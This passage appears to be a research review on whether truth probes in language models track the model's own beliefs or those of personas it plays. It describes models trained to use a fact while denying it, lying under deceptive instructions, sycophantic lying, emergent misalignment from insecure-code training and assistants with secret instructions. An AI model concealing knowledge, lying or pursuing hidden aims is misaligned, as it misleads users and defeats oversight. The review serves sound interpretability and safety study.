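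Zhu and colleagues describe the truth of the statement in the story as the model's own belief. That goes too far, because the story's pitcher of milk is fictional. The label marks whether the statement matches what the narrator has established, and a model needs to keep track of that to continue any story, regardless of what the model represents about the real world.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found that similar probes work on models that process video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports evidence that these representations become more reliable with model size and post-training. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that the representations are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

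Steele, Wen and Han (2026) investigated how a network keeps a character's belief separate from the truth in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their prompts, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". By copying small parts of the activations from one prompt to another, the researchers found two components that control the answer.

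One component stores a colour. Steele and colleagues located it using questions about belief, but changing it altered answers to questions about reality 87 to 95 per cent as effectively as answers about belief. The stored colour therefore does not seem to be marked as Anna's view or as fact. The other component, at the end of the question, selects whether the model gives Anna's colour or the real one. When the researchers copied this selector from an unrelated sentence about a belief, a model that would have given the real colour gave Anna's instead in every test, and never the colour from the unrelated sentence. Removing the selector for belief from OLMo-2 reduced its correct answers about Anna from 96 per cent to zero.

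These experiments also show that a probe can find information that the computation under study does not use. A probe on the activations at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality, but the component that controlled the answer did not depend on this distinction.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, finds that a shared selector also handles paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. If role-play works similarly, a network could represent both the Victorian and the modern view of light, and the persona would determine which one appears in its output. However, the cup's colour comes from the prompt, while a model playing Darwin has to draw on what it learned in training.

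### Training a model to be wrong for one character

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of twelve sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. Bob's errors follow rules. For sums, he accepts an answer if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59.

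The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. On prompts with Bob, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly still matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the output.

The hardest test used Alice's easy questions to train the probe and Bob's difficult ones to test it. A probe that reproduced Bob's errors would have an AUROC of 0.53, and one that matched a probe on Alice's prompts would have 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the difference. When the test questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89 per cent.

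Mallen and colleagues also tried probes trained without labels. One kind looks for a score that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. As with a reliable liar, the answers are just as consistent when reversed, so the researchers needed labelled examples to decide which end of the score meant "true".

The quirky models show that a network can retain the right answer while a character gives the wrong one. This is less surprising given that the models had learned to add before Bob was introduced, and fine-tuning changed them only slightly. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76 to 69 per cent. Some prompts also ask whether Bob thinks a city is a capital, so the model answers correctly when it reports his mistaken belief. The results still match those of Joshi and colleagues, whose transformer also seemed to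 work out the true answer when an agent gave a false one.

Several groups have since looked for other ways to extract what a model knows but doesn't say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it. The technique that worked best in every setting was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model complete it, which requires no access to the activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona in the same model to report what the model knows.

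### Fifteen historical characters

Bob is an artificial character with a few strange rules, whereas a model playing Darwin has to reproduce a whole worldview. Sturgeon and colleagues tested fifteen such personas, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B but also in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

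For each persona, Claude wrote two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The persona would have believed the statements in the first set and rejected those in the second. For Darwin in 1882, the first set includes the claim that the aether transmits light waves, and the second includes invented events from before his time. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracked only the truth should treat them alike.

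The researchers induced the personas in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt describing the character and a list of biographical facts. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training used a written description of the character's worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples (in this case, mostly bad medical advice) makes a model harmful much more widely.

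When asked for details such as their name and birthplace, the Llama models answered as the character 100 per cent of the time with a system prompt and 98 per cent of the time after persona fine-tuning. The table shows how much three kinds of training changed Llama's probe scores on false statements, and the results of two behavioural tests.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
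|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are measured on the calibrated scale, with probes retrained on each fine-tuned model. The first two rows concern beliefs of the persona's era, and the last row concerns falsehoods about historical evils, such as Holocaust denial. The shifts were smaller in Qwen, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

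The 0.124 for character training is how much more the persona's beliefs rose than the falsehoods the persona would reject, according to a later analysis by Sturgeon and colleagues, although they list it beside the other figures as a simple shift. It comes from layer 30, where the original probe, trained on plain text, separated true from false statements no better than chance in a chat format. At layer 56, where that probe worked well, the same difference was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. Character training therefore had a larger effect, but the table's first two rows measure the effect differently.

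After persona fine-tuning, the era's mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, while true statements that were accepted at the time scored 0.86. Although the model almost always introduced itself as Darwin, it still placed his mistaken beliefs slightly nearer to typical falsehoods than to typical truths.

### What the models did when challenged

In the first behavioural test, the researchers put a false claim into the model's previous reply, in the character's voice, and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the model's next reply stood by the claim. In the second test, they asked the model a follow-up question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true.

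After persona fine-tuning, Llama stood by 14 per cent of the era's mistaken beliefs, 65 per cent of the era's true beliefs and 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods that the persona would reject. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. A cautious naturalist might well back down when told that experts disagree, but he couldn't have known which of his beliefs later science would overturn. The difference between 14 and 65 per cent is therefore evidence that modern knowledge affected what the character wrote, though part of the difference may arise because the true beliefs were already better established in the persona's lifetime.

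Probe scores also helped to predict which mistaken beliefs the fine-tuned models would defend. The models defended statements one standard deviation below the average score about 7 per cent of the time, and those one standard deviation above it 27 per cent of the time. The correlation was modest (0.21), but it appeared for fourteen of the fifteen personas, which makes it less likely that the probe was detecting something irrelevant to the model's replies.

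Character training produced much firmer commitment to the character's beliefs. Llama stood by 62 per cent of the era's mistaken beliefs, compared with 13.5 per cent of the falsehoods that the persona would reject. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar spread from a narrower kind of training. Ten models trained only on brief reactions that stem from one belief about the self, such as being incapable, moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief on parts of a clinical questionnaire that the training had not covered. The questionnaire measures only a model's stated beliefs, so these results don't show whether a probe's readings would also have changed.

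Emergent misalignment changed both the probe scores and the behaviour. In Llama, scores rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities and by 0.27 for statements praising the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. Praise for the people responsible is partly a matter of values, but whether the Holocaust happened is a question of fact. Larger amounts of harmful training generally produced larger shifts, up to 0.51 in a model trained on three harmful datasets.

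The researchers checked whether the misaligned models had simply been trained more. They trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number as in the bad medical advice dataset. Scores for her era's false beliefs rose by 0.17, while scores for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.44 in the matching misaligned model. The amount of training therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, though the evidence comes from a single persona and compares different kinds of statement.

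The behavioural results for misalignment are harder to interpret. The rates of 56 and 82 per cent cover thirteen categories of statement, including plain factual errors whose probe scores hardly moved. Larger shifts in a category's probe scores didn't reliably go with firmer defence of its claims, so some of the firmness may be a general unwillingness to back down. But Llama did stand by misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56 against 35 per cent).

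### Why the two kinds of falsehood still separate

One result seems to contradict the small shift of 0.05 after persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much each statement's probe score changed when they induced a persona, and the change was higher for falsehoods the persona would believe than for those it would reject. At layer 56 of Llama, the difference was 0.93 after persona fine-tuning and 0.86 with a system prompt, and it was positive for all fifteen personas.

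The rise of 0.05 is how far the era's beliefs moved on the calibrated scale, whereas the 0.93 is the difference between the movements of two groups, apparently in the probe's raw units (the z in the formula above). The breakdown for layer 30 shows how such a difference can arise without any belief moving towards "true".

| Kind of statement | Change with a system prompt | Change after persona fine-tuning |
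|---|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the persona's era | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, but the persona would believe it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |

Every score fell, including those of true statements, so much of the fall must come from the new context and not from a change in the estimated facts. Scores for the era's mistaken beliefs fell least. After fine-tuning, they hardly changed, while scores for falsehoods that the persona would reject fell by 1.67, a difference of 1.60. Layer 30 is the less reliable layer, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Calibration removes a fall that affects true and false statements equally, so a large raw difference can accompany a small calibrated shift.

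The size of the difference also depends on the probe. For character training at layer 56, it is 0.04 on the calibrated scale with the original model's probe, 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction but new calibration. All three are positive, so the effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

In Llama, part of the effect doesn't depend on which character the model is playing. In a separate test with biographical facts in the prompt, its raw difference was 0.88 when the facts described the right person and 0.67 when they described the other personas. Neutral facts, such as one about the climate of Antarctica, produced a difference of about 0.33. Llama may be responding partly to signs that the text is about the past. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive difference.

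The probe might also have been detecting what the persona would endorse instead of what is true. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish the two kinds of falsehood. It was 95 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of the truth probe. The network can therefore hold information about who would accept a claim separately from information about whether it is true, as it would need to if it were a mixture over authors with a separate world state. This check isn't decisive, because one set of falsehoods contains many abandoned theories and the other many invented events, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the type of statement without representing anybody's opinion.

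On the world-state definition of credence, the model uses the same estimate of what is true for every character. Taken strictly, this predicts that changing the persona won't shift the scores of either kind of falsehood relative to known truths and falsehoods. After persona fine-tuning, these scores do shift slightly. The shifts could come from the probe, or the estimate could depend slightly on the character.

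Another test uses modern truths that the persona's era rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. If the model had replaced its own estimate of what is true with the persona's, the probe scores for these truths should have fallen relative to those for truths the era accepted. Prompting and persona fine-tuning caused no significant drop, which suggests that the estimate is largely shared across characters and that the character mainly affects what the model writes. Character training did lower the relative scores in Llama, by 0.146, on the retrained probe but not on the original one. The model also denied modern truths more often, which suggests that the drop was real.

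Further training can change an estimate even if characters share it. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. If they are right and the estimate is shared, a misaligned model should give Holocaust denial a higher score even when a prompt tells it to play an honest historian. If the harmful persona has its own estimate, the score should fall back when the model plays the historian. Sturgeon and colleagues scored their misaligned models on bare statements, with no other character to play, so the results fit either explanation.

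## When internal truth signals change with the role

Role play moved the truth probes of Sturgeon and colleagues only slightly. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report much larger changes. In their experiments, mainly on Google's post-trained Gemma 3 27B, a few exchanges were enough to make a probe rank false answers above true ones. Geng and colleagues had already found that models' stated positions drift over long conversations, and the newer experiments show that an internal signal can drift with them.

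### The factuality direction and its margin

Lampinen and colleagues' probe scores answers to yes-or-no questions. They collected general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" already written as the reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. Because Gemma didn't choose the reply, they could compare right and wrong answers to the same question. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the questions to find the direction in the activations that best separates factual answers from non-factual ones.

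They summarise the result as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the same question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall. Like Sturgeon and colleagues' calibrated scale, the margin doesn't change when the scores of true and false answers shift equally, and one of the conversations lowered all the scores somewhat.

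### Opposite day

The first test was a three-exchange conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Gemma's scripted replies then include two false claims, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Before the conversation, the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers to science questions it had not seen. The announcement alone weakened the separation, and the two examples reversed it. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did a factuality probe on the smaller Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

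Gemma's own answers also changed, from 99 per cent correct on the general questions with no earlier conversation to 11.8 per cent on opposite day. It was following an instruction, so the reversal is poor evidence that it had changed its estimate of the size of the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect which reply was the right behaviour. This is usually the factual reply, because post-training rewards factual answers.

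They therefore fitted a more robust direction, using each question both in an empty prompt and after the opposite-day conversation, and always labelling the true answer as factual. A probe that detected only the expected reply would get about half of these examples wrong, so the fit had to find a direction that works with or without the instruction. They used this direction in the later experiments.

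### Conversations that reverse the signal

One of the conversations was a published exchange with another model about whether it was conscious. Another, which a language model wrote, has an assistant describe the spiritual power of chakras and end up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues put Gemma's name into both and presented them to Gemma as its own past replies. As each conversation went on, they measured the margin for the general questions and for questions on its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

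The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern, and the table shows how many of them matched the answers the researchers counted as factual.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
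| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and continued through the later layers. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as possible. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker reversal and the 4B version hardly changed, perhaps because small models make less use of a long context.

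The signal could also change back. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, it swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the assistant criticises them. The margin for the chakra questions then regained much, but not all, of what it had lost. Unexpectedly, the margin for the general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly, so a change in the margin doesn't always come with a change in the answers.

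Stories moved the margin much less than conversations did. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma, just before it answered, along a direction that predicts "yes". On the chakra questions, this made "yes" more likely with no earlier conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had the same effect in both settings. The steering direction came from a different position in the text than the factuality direction, so this doesn't show that the factuality signal affects Gemma's answers.

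### What the reversals could mean

One explanation is that Gemma's estimate of the facts depends on the character it is playing. There would then be no single world state behind all its characters, at least on these topics, which would explain why the answers and the probe's readings changed together. But it is hard to call such an estimate a belief if it switches with each reply in an argument and partly recovers after one request for a review. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes as role play, and they doubt that Gemma's underlying knowledge or beliefs changed.

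Another explanation is that the probe detects the answer expected of the current speaker. The original probe seems to have worked this way on opposite day. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a related result in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, where they asked two post-trained models to judge statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under neutral instructions, but only about 10 per cent under deceptive ones. Under all three instructions, probes could predict from the activations whether the model was about to answer "True" or "False".

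Long and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the model keeps the factual signal and later layers reverse the answer. They fitted a separate probe for each instruction, so the probe for deceptive prompts could have detected either the coming reply or the truth with its sign reversed. They also found that deceptive instructions changed the activations most in the early and middle layers, earlier than their account suggests.

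The sturdier direction stays correct when an instruction reverses every answer, which makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. But a speaker on opposite day knowingly says false things on request, while the speaker in the chakras conversation appears to mean what he says. A direction that tracked what the current speaker sincerely believes would therefore stay correct on opposite day and still reverse in the conversations. It would swing back and forth in the argument and barely move after a story, since a storyteller doesn't claim that the plot is true. It would also stay the same on general science, because people who believe in chakras still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. This version fits the results at least as well as a change in the model's own estimate does, and such a direction would help a network predict text by many authors. Nobody has yet tested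 it against the alternative.

Another explanation for the consciousness results is that the question has no settled answer. The researchers counted a denial of experience as factual, but philosophers disagree about whether language models could have experiences, and someone might reasonably change their credence after hearing arguments. The answer also depends on who "you" refers to. If the conversation has established a conscious character, "yes" is the right answer about that character, just as "yes" is right when someone playing Darwin is asked "Are you a naturalist?" This ambiguity may explain why Gemma's score on identity questions fell from 90 to 63 per cent after the conversation in which the assistant becomes a god. Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakras conversation partly because its questions should be less ambiguous, so this explanation is weaker there.

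### Probes that learn something close to truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised doubts about truth probes before these experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had fitted to statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. On Meta's LLaMA 30b, probes trained without the set of scientific facts classified those facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. After they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set, it was still only 53 to 60 per cent.

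The results of Long and colleagues include a formula, taken from Bürger and colleagues, that shows how this can happen:

$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here x is the list of activations for a statement and μ is an average. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks truth whether or not the statement is negated, while t_P tracks a signal that reverses under negation. If every training statement is affirmative, p is always 1 and a probe can't separate the two directions. Suppose that for a true affirmative statement, t_G adds 1 to the probe's score and t_P adds 2, for a total of 3. A true negated statement then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and a false negated one scores −1 + 2 = 1. The probe gets every negated statement wrong, even though t_G alone would classify them correctly.

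*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial reply. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 classified negations almost perfectly backwards, but probes in the middle layers classified them well. Depth alone can't explain the earlier failure, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann used the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers. Their probes were also small neural networks, which may pick up accidental patterns more easily than linear probes do.

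Fitting a probe to opposite-day examples keeps it from relying on one signal that usually accompanies truth, much as adding negated statements keeps it from relying on t_P. The probe can still rely on any other signal that accompanies truth in both the ordinary and opposite-day examples, and a conversation that Lampinen and colleagues didn't train on might reverse that signal.

Levinstein and Herrmann think some of these signals can't be removed. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks or are "believed by person X". A probe that had learned to detect any of these properties instead of truth would do well on the usual tests. The consciousness questions also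 have no agreed answers, so by this argument researchers couldn't train a probe on them or check its scores for them.

They leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and they think a network that only predicts words may need accurate beliefs too. They object that the available probes couldn't settle the question.

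### Finding Alice's opinion instead

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem of labels by looking for the structure that any set of beliefs should have. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a yes-or-no question, creates one version that ends in "yes" (x⁺) and another that ends in "no" (x⁻), and fits a probe p that minimises the sum, over many questions, of

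$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term applies the rule that the two probabilities should add up to 1, which Mallen and colleagues' unlabelled probes also used. The second term is small when at least one of the probabilities is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question satisfies this formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every question, though the probe had learned nothing about the answers. Levinstein and Herrmann saw this kind of failure in practice. Their probes met the conditions almost perfectly but were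 only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, and most had learned which statements contained a negation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods that were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, the methods often sorted the prompts by that word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When each prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion of the film rather than the reviewer's. In a subtler version, the examples showed that Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes fitted by contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answers about new companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly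 still gave the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same weakness. A model that predicts internet text needs to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. A consistency test could therefore detect a simulated author's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues admit, however, that their probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs at all. In the simpler experiment with her, the probe could have succeeded by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one in the suggested answer.

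Ordinary probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so these failures don't directly undermine the probes of Lampinen or Sturgeon. Lampinen and colleagues found contrast-consistent search less reliable than their labelled probe on Gemma, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

### Several truth signals at once

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to explain why labelled probes succeed in some cases and fail in others. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across nearly all subjects and others in only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about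 0.55.

One test covered sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as the lies. With these labels, a probe that detected literal truth should score near 0, and one that detected whether the speaker said what was expected should score near 1. A score in the middle suggests that the probes detected some of each, or neither.

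A single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so the earlier failures don't prove that a general truth direction doesn't exist. But this direction may have little effect on the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along directions specific to one subject slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend of narrower ones, and that a probe can detect the blend but only the narrower directions influence the output. If so, the general direction would not meet a requirement shared by several definitions of belief, that the system use the state to produce its output.

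Post-training seems to make the signals differ more. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethics) detected sycophantic lying with a score of 0.74 in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the post-trained version. The sycophantic cases are those where a speaker's expected answer differs from the model's earlier answer, so probes fitted to plain facts may be least reliable in the role-play cases where they are of interest.

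### Why the studies disagree

If a model has several truth signals, two probes can agree on plain facts and still disagree once the model plays a role. The studies by Lampinen et al. and Sturgeon et al. also differed in nearly every part of their designs.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Training examples for the probe | Plain statements, with no chat | Chat questions with "Yes" or "No" as the reply |
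| What the probe scores | A statement in the user's message | An answer in the model's own reply |
| How the model acquires the role | A description, biographical facts or further training | Earlier replies that argue for a position |
| Claims | Abandoned beliefs of a historical period | The subject of the conversation |
| Main result | Small shifts, except after deeper training | Reversal |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Gemma models changed more and Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of them. Where the claim appears may matter more. A statement in the user's message may lead the network to assess the claim, while a "Yes" in the model's own reply also shows what the speaker holds to be true. In Steele and colleagues' experiments on the colour of a cup, a selector at the end of the question determined whether the answer followed a character's belief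 or reality, which suggests how this could work. A probe at the answer would then come after that selection. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they put the statements into the model's own turn. They still used a probe fitted to plain statements, so their test changed the position of the statements but not the kind of data used to fit the probe.

The earlier replies seem the easiest difference to test. A description of Darwin identifies him, but the speaker in the chakras conversation has already defended the claims that the probe scores over several exchanges. The probe might be detecting whether an answer agrees with the earlier text, a possibility Sturgeon and colleagues raise about their own probes. In the two-sided argument, though, the earlier text contained both positions and the signal still followed the current speaker, so the probe would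 have to track agreement with that speaker in particular. Character training, which also relies on the character's own reflections, moved Llama's scores more than a description did, as one would expect if the effect depends on how much the character has argued.

One experiment could reconcile the results. A single model would play Darwin through several exchanges in which he defends the aether, and both kinds of probe would score the same claims in the user's message and in the reply. In comparison conversations, the model would lie about the aether on instruction or write a story about someone who believes in it. If only the scores of Darwin's own answers reversed, the probes would probably be detecting his opinion. If the scores of the user's statements also reversed, and the model began to rely on the aether in calculations unrelated to Darwin, the role would have changed what the model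 treats as true.

To study degrees of belief, the researchers could follow a suggestion from Levinstein and Herrmann and replace disputed facts with chances. In their example, an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, so a claim that the next ball is purple deserves a credence of 0.4. A gambler who feels sure of purple and a cautious statistician would give different answers about the same urn, but a probe that tracked the model's own estimate should return 0.4 in both roles.

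## Assistants as one simulated character

The gambler and the statistician are roles that a prompt assigns, but most chatbot users assign no role and talk to the Assistant. If any speaker in the system has credences that count as the model's own, the Assistant is the obvious candidate. Whether its credences do count depends on whether post-training creates a new kind of speaker or mainly adds weight to one that the pretrained model could already imitate.

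### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mainly changes the weights on personas learned in pretraining. They credit the idea to Janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others. According to the forum version of the essay, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant in a chat might be like. Post-training then acts as evidence about these hypotheses. When developers train the network to answer x with y, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further. On this view, one can predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

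If a stands for a possible Assistant and D for the training examples, each a prompt x with a reply y, a strict reading gives

$$p(a \mid D) \propto p(a) \prod_k p(y_k \mid x_k, a)$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with training examples in place of the words of a document. Marks and colleagues consider the strict reading somewhat too strong for the evidence. They claim instead that post-training refines the Assistant, which remains a simulated character.

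*The persona selection model* advises readers to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the Assistant and to be wary of attributing them to the network. The essay doesn't quite follow this advice. It describes training that raises the network's "credence" that the Assistant lives in the 19th century, and the instruction that Berger and Dung quoted refers to the network's "beliefs". One commenter objected that this wording brings back the anthropomorphism the essay warns against, and proposed replacing "beliefs" with the network's probabilities over possible Assistants.

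With that correction, each possible Assistant has credences about the world, and the network has a distribution over which Assistant is speaking. The essay explicitly doesn't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, so the same problem arises with a mixture over Assistants instead of authors.

### What narrow training implies about the speaker

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence for the account, for example in models that researchers trained to insert security flaws into code. The persona selection model explains this in terms of the sort of character who would add such a flaw. This table uses invented weights and probabilities to show how one training example could work.

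| Possible Assistant | Weight before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Careless | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three Assistants might supply it with a probability of 0.9, and their weights wouldn't change. Similarly, when researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but rewrote the prompts to request it, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

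A critic in the comments on *The persona selection model* argued that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed friendly would also have seemed to fit the theory. A co-author of the essay answered that the flaws in the training data were too blatant for ordinary carelessness, and that the right comparison is with the model before training. The table supports the second point. If careless Assistants start with a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.02, they end up with 0.78, but the malicious one still rises from 0.01 to 0.19. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. He also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which is fair because the account doesn't specify how far a given example should move the weights.

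A later paper, *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), tests the account on an assistant with secret instructions, for instance to love owls and spread that love in every reply. It starts from the prediction that a pretrained model should already contain the ingredients of the Assistant, so researchers can learn about the post-trained model by questioning its pretrained version. The result in the paper's title favours this prediction.

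*Story Imprinting* (2026) fits the strict reading less easily. After a model was fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, its assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. A story in which a friendly person talks about crows is not direct evidence about a chatbot. Bayes' rule produces this effect only if the network already treats friendly characters as likely to share other habits, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

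### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how the Assistant relates to the other characters a network can play. They prompted post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the replies in which it had taken on that role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

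The main direction was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary replies lay 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activations for ordinary replies minus the average for the roles. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo.

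To test whether post-training had created the Assistant axis, Lu and colleagues used it to steer pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered models wrote more about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less about religious purposes. The Assistant end of the axis therefore seems to come largely from helpful people in the pretraining text, while its association with being an AI seems to come from post-training. They also found nearly the same main directions in pretrained Gemma as in its post-trained version, but this is weaker evidence because the pretrained model was processing replies that the post-trained one had written.

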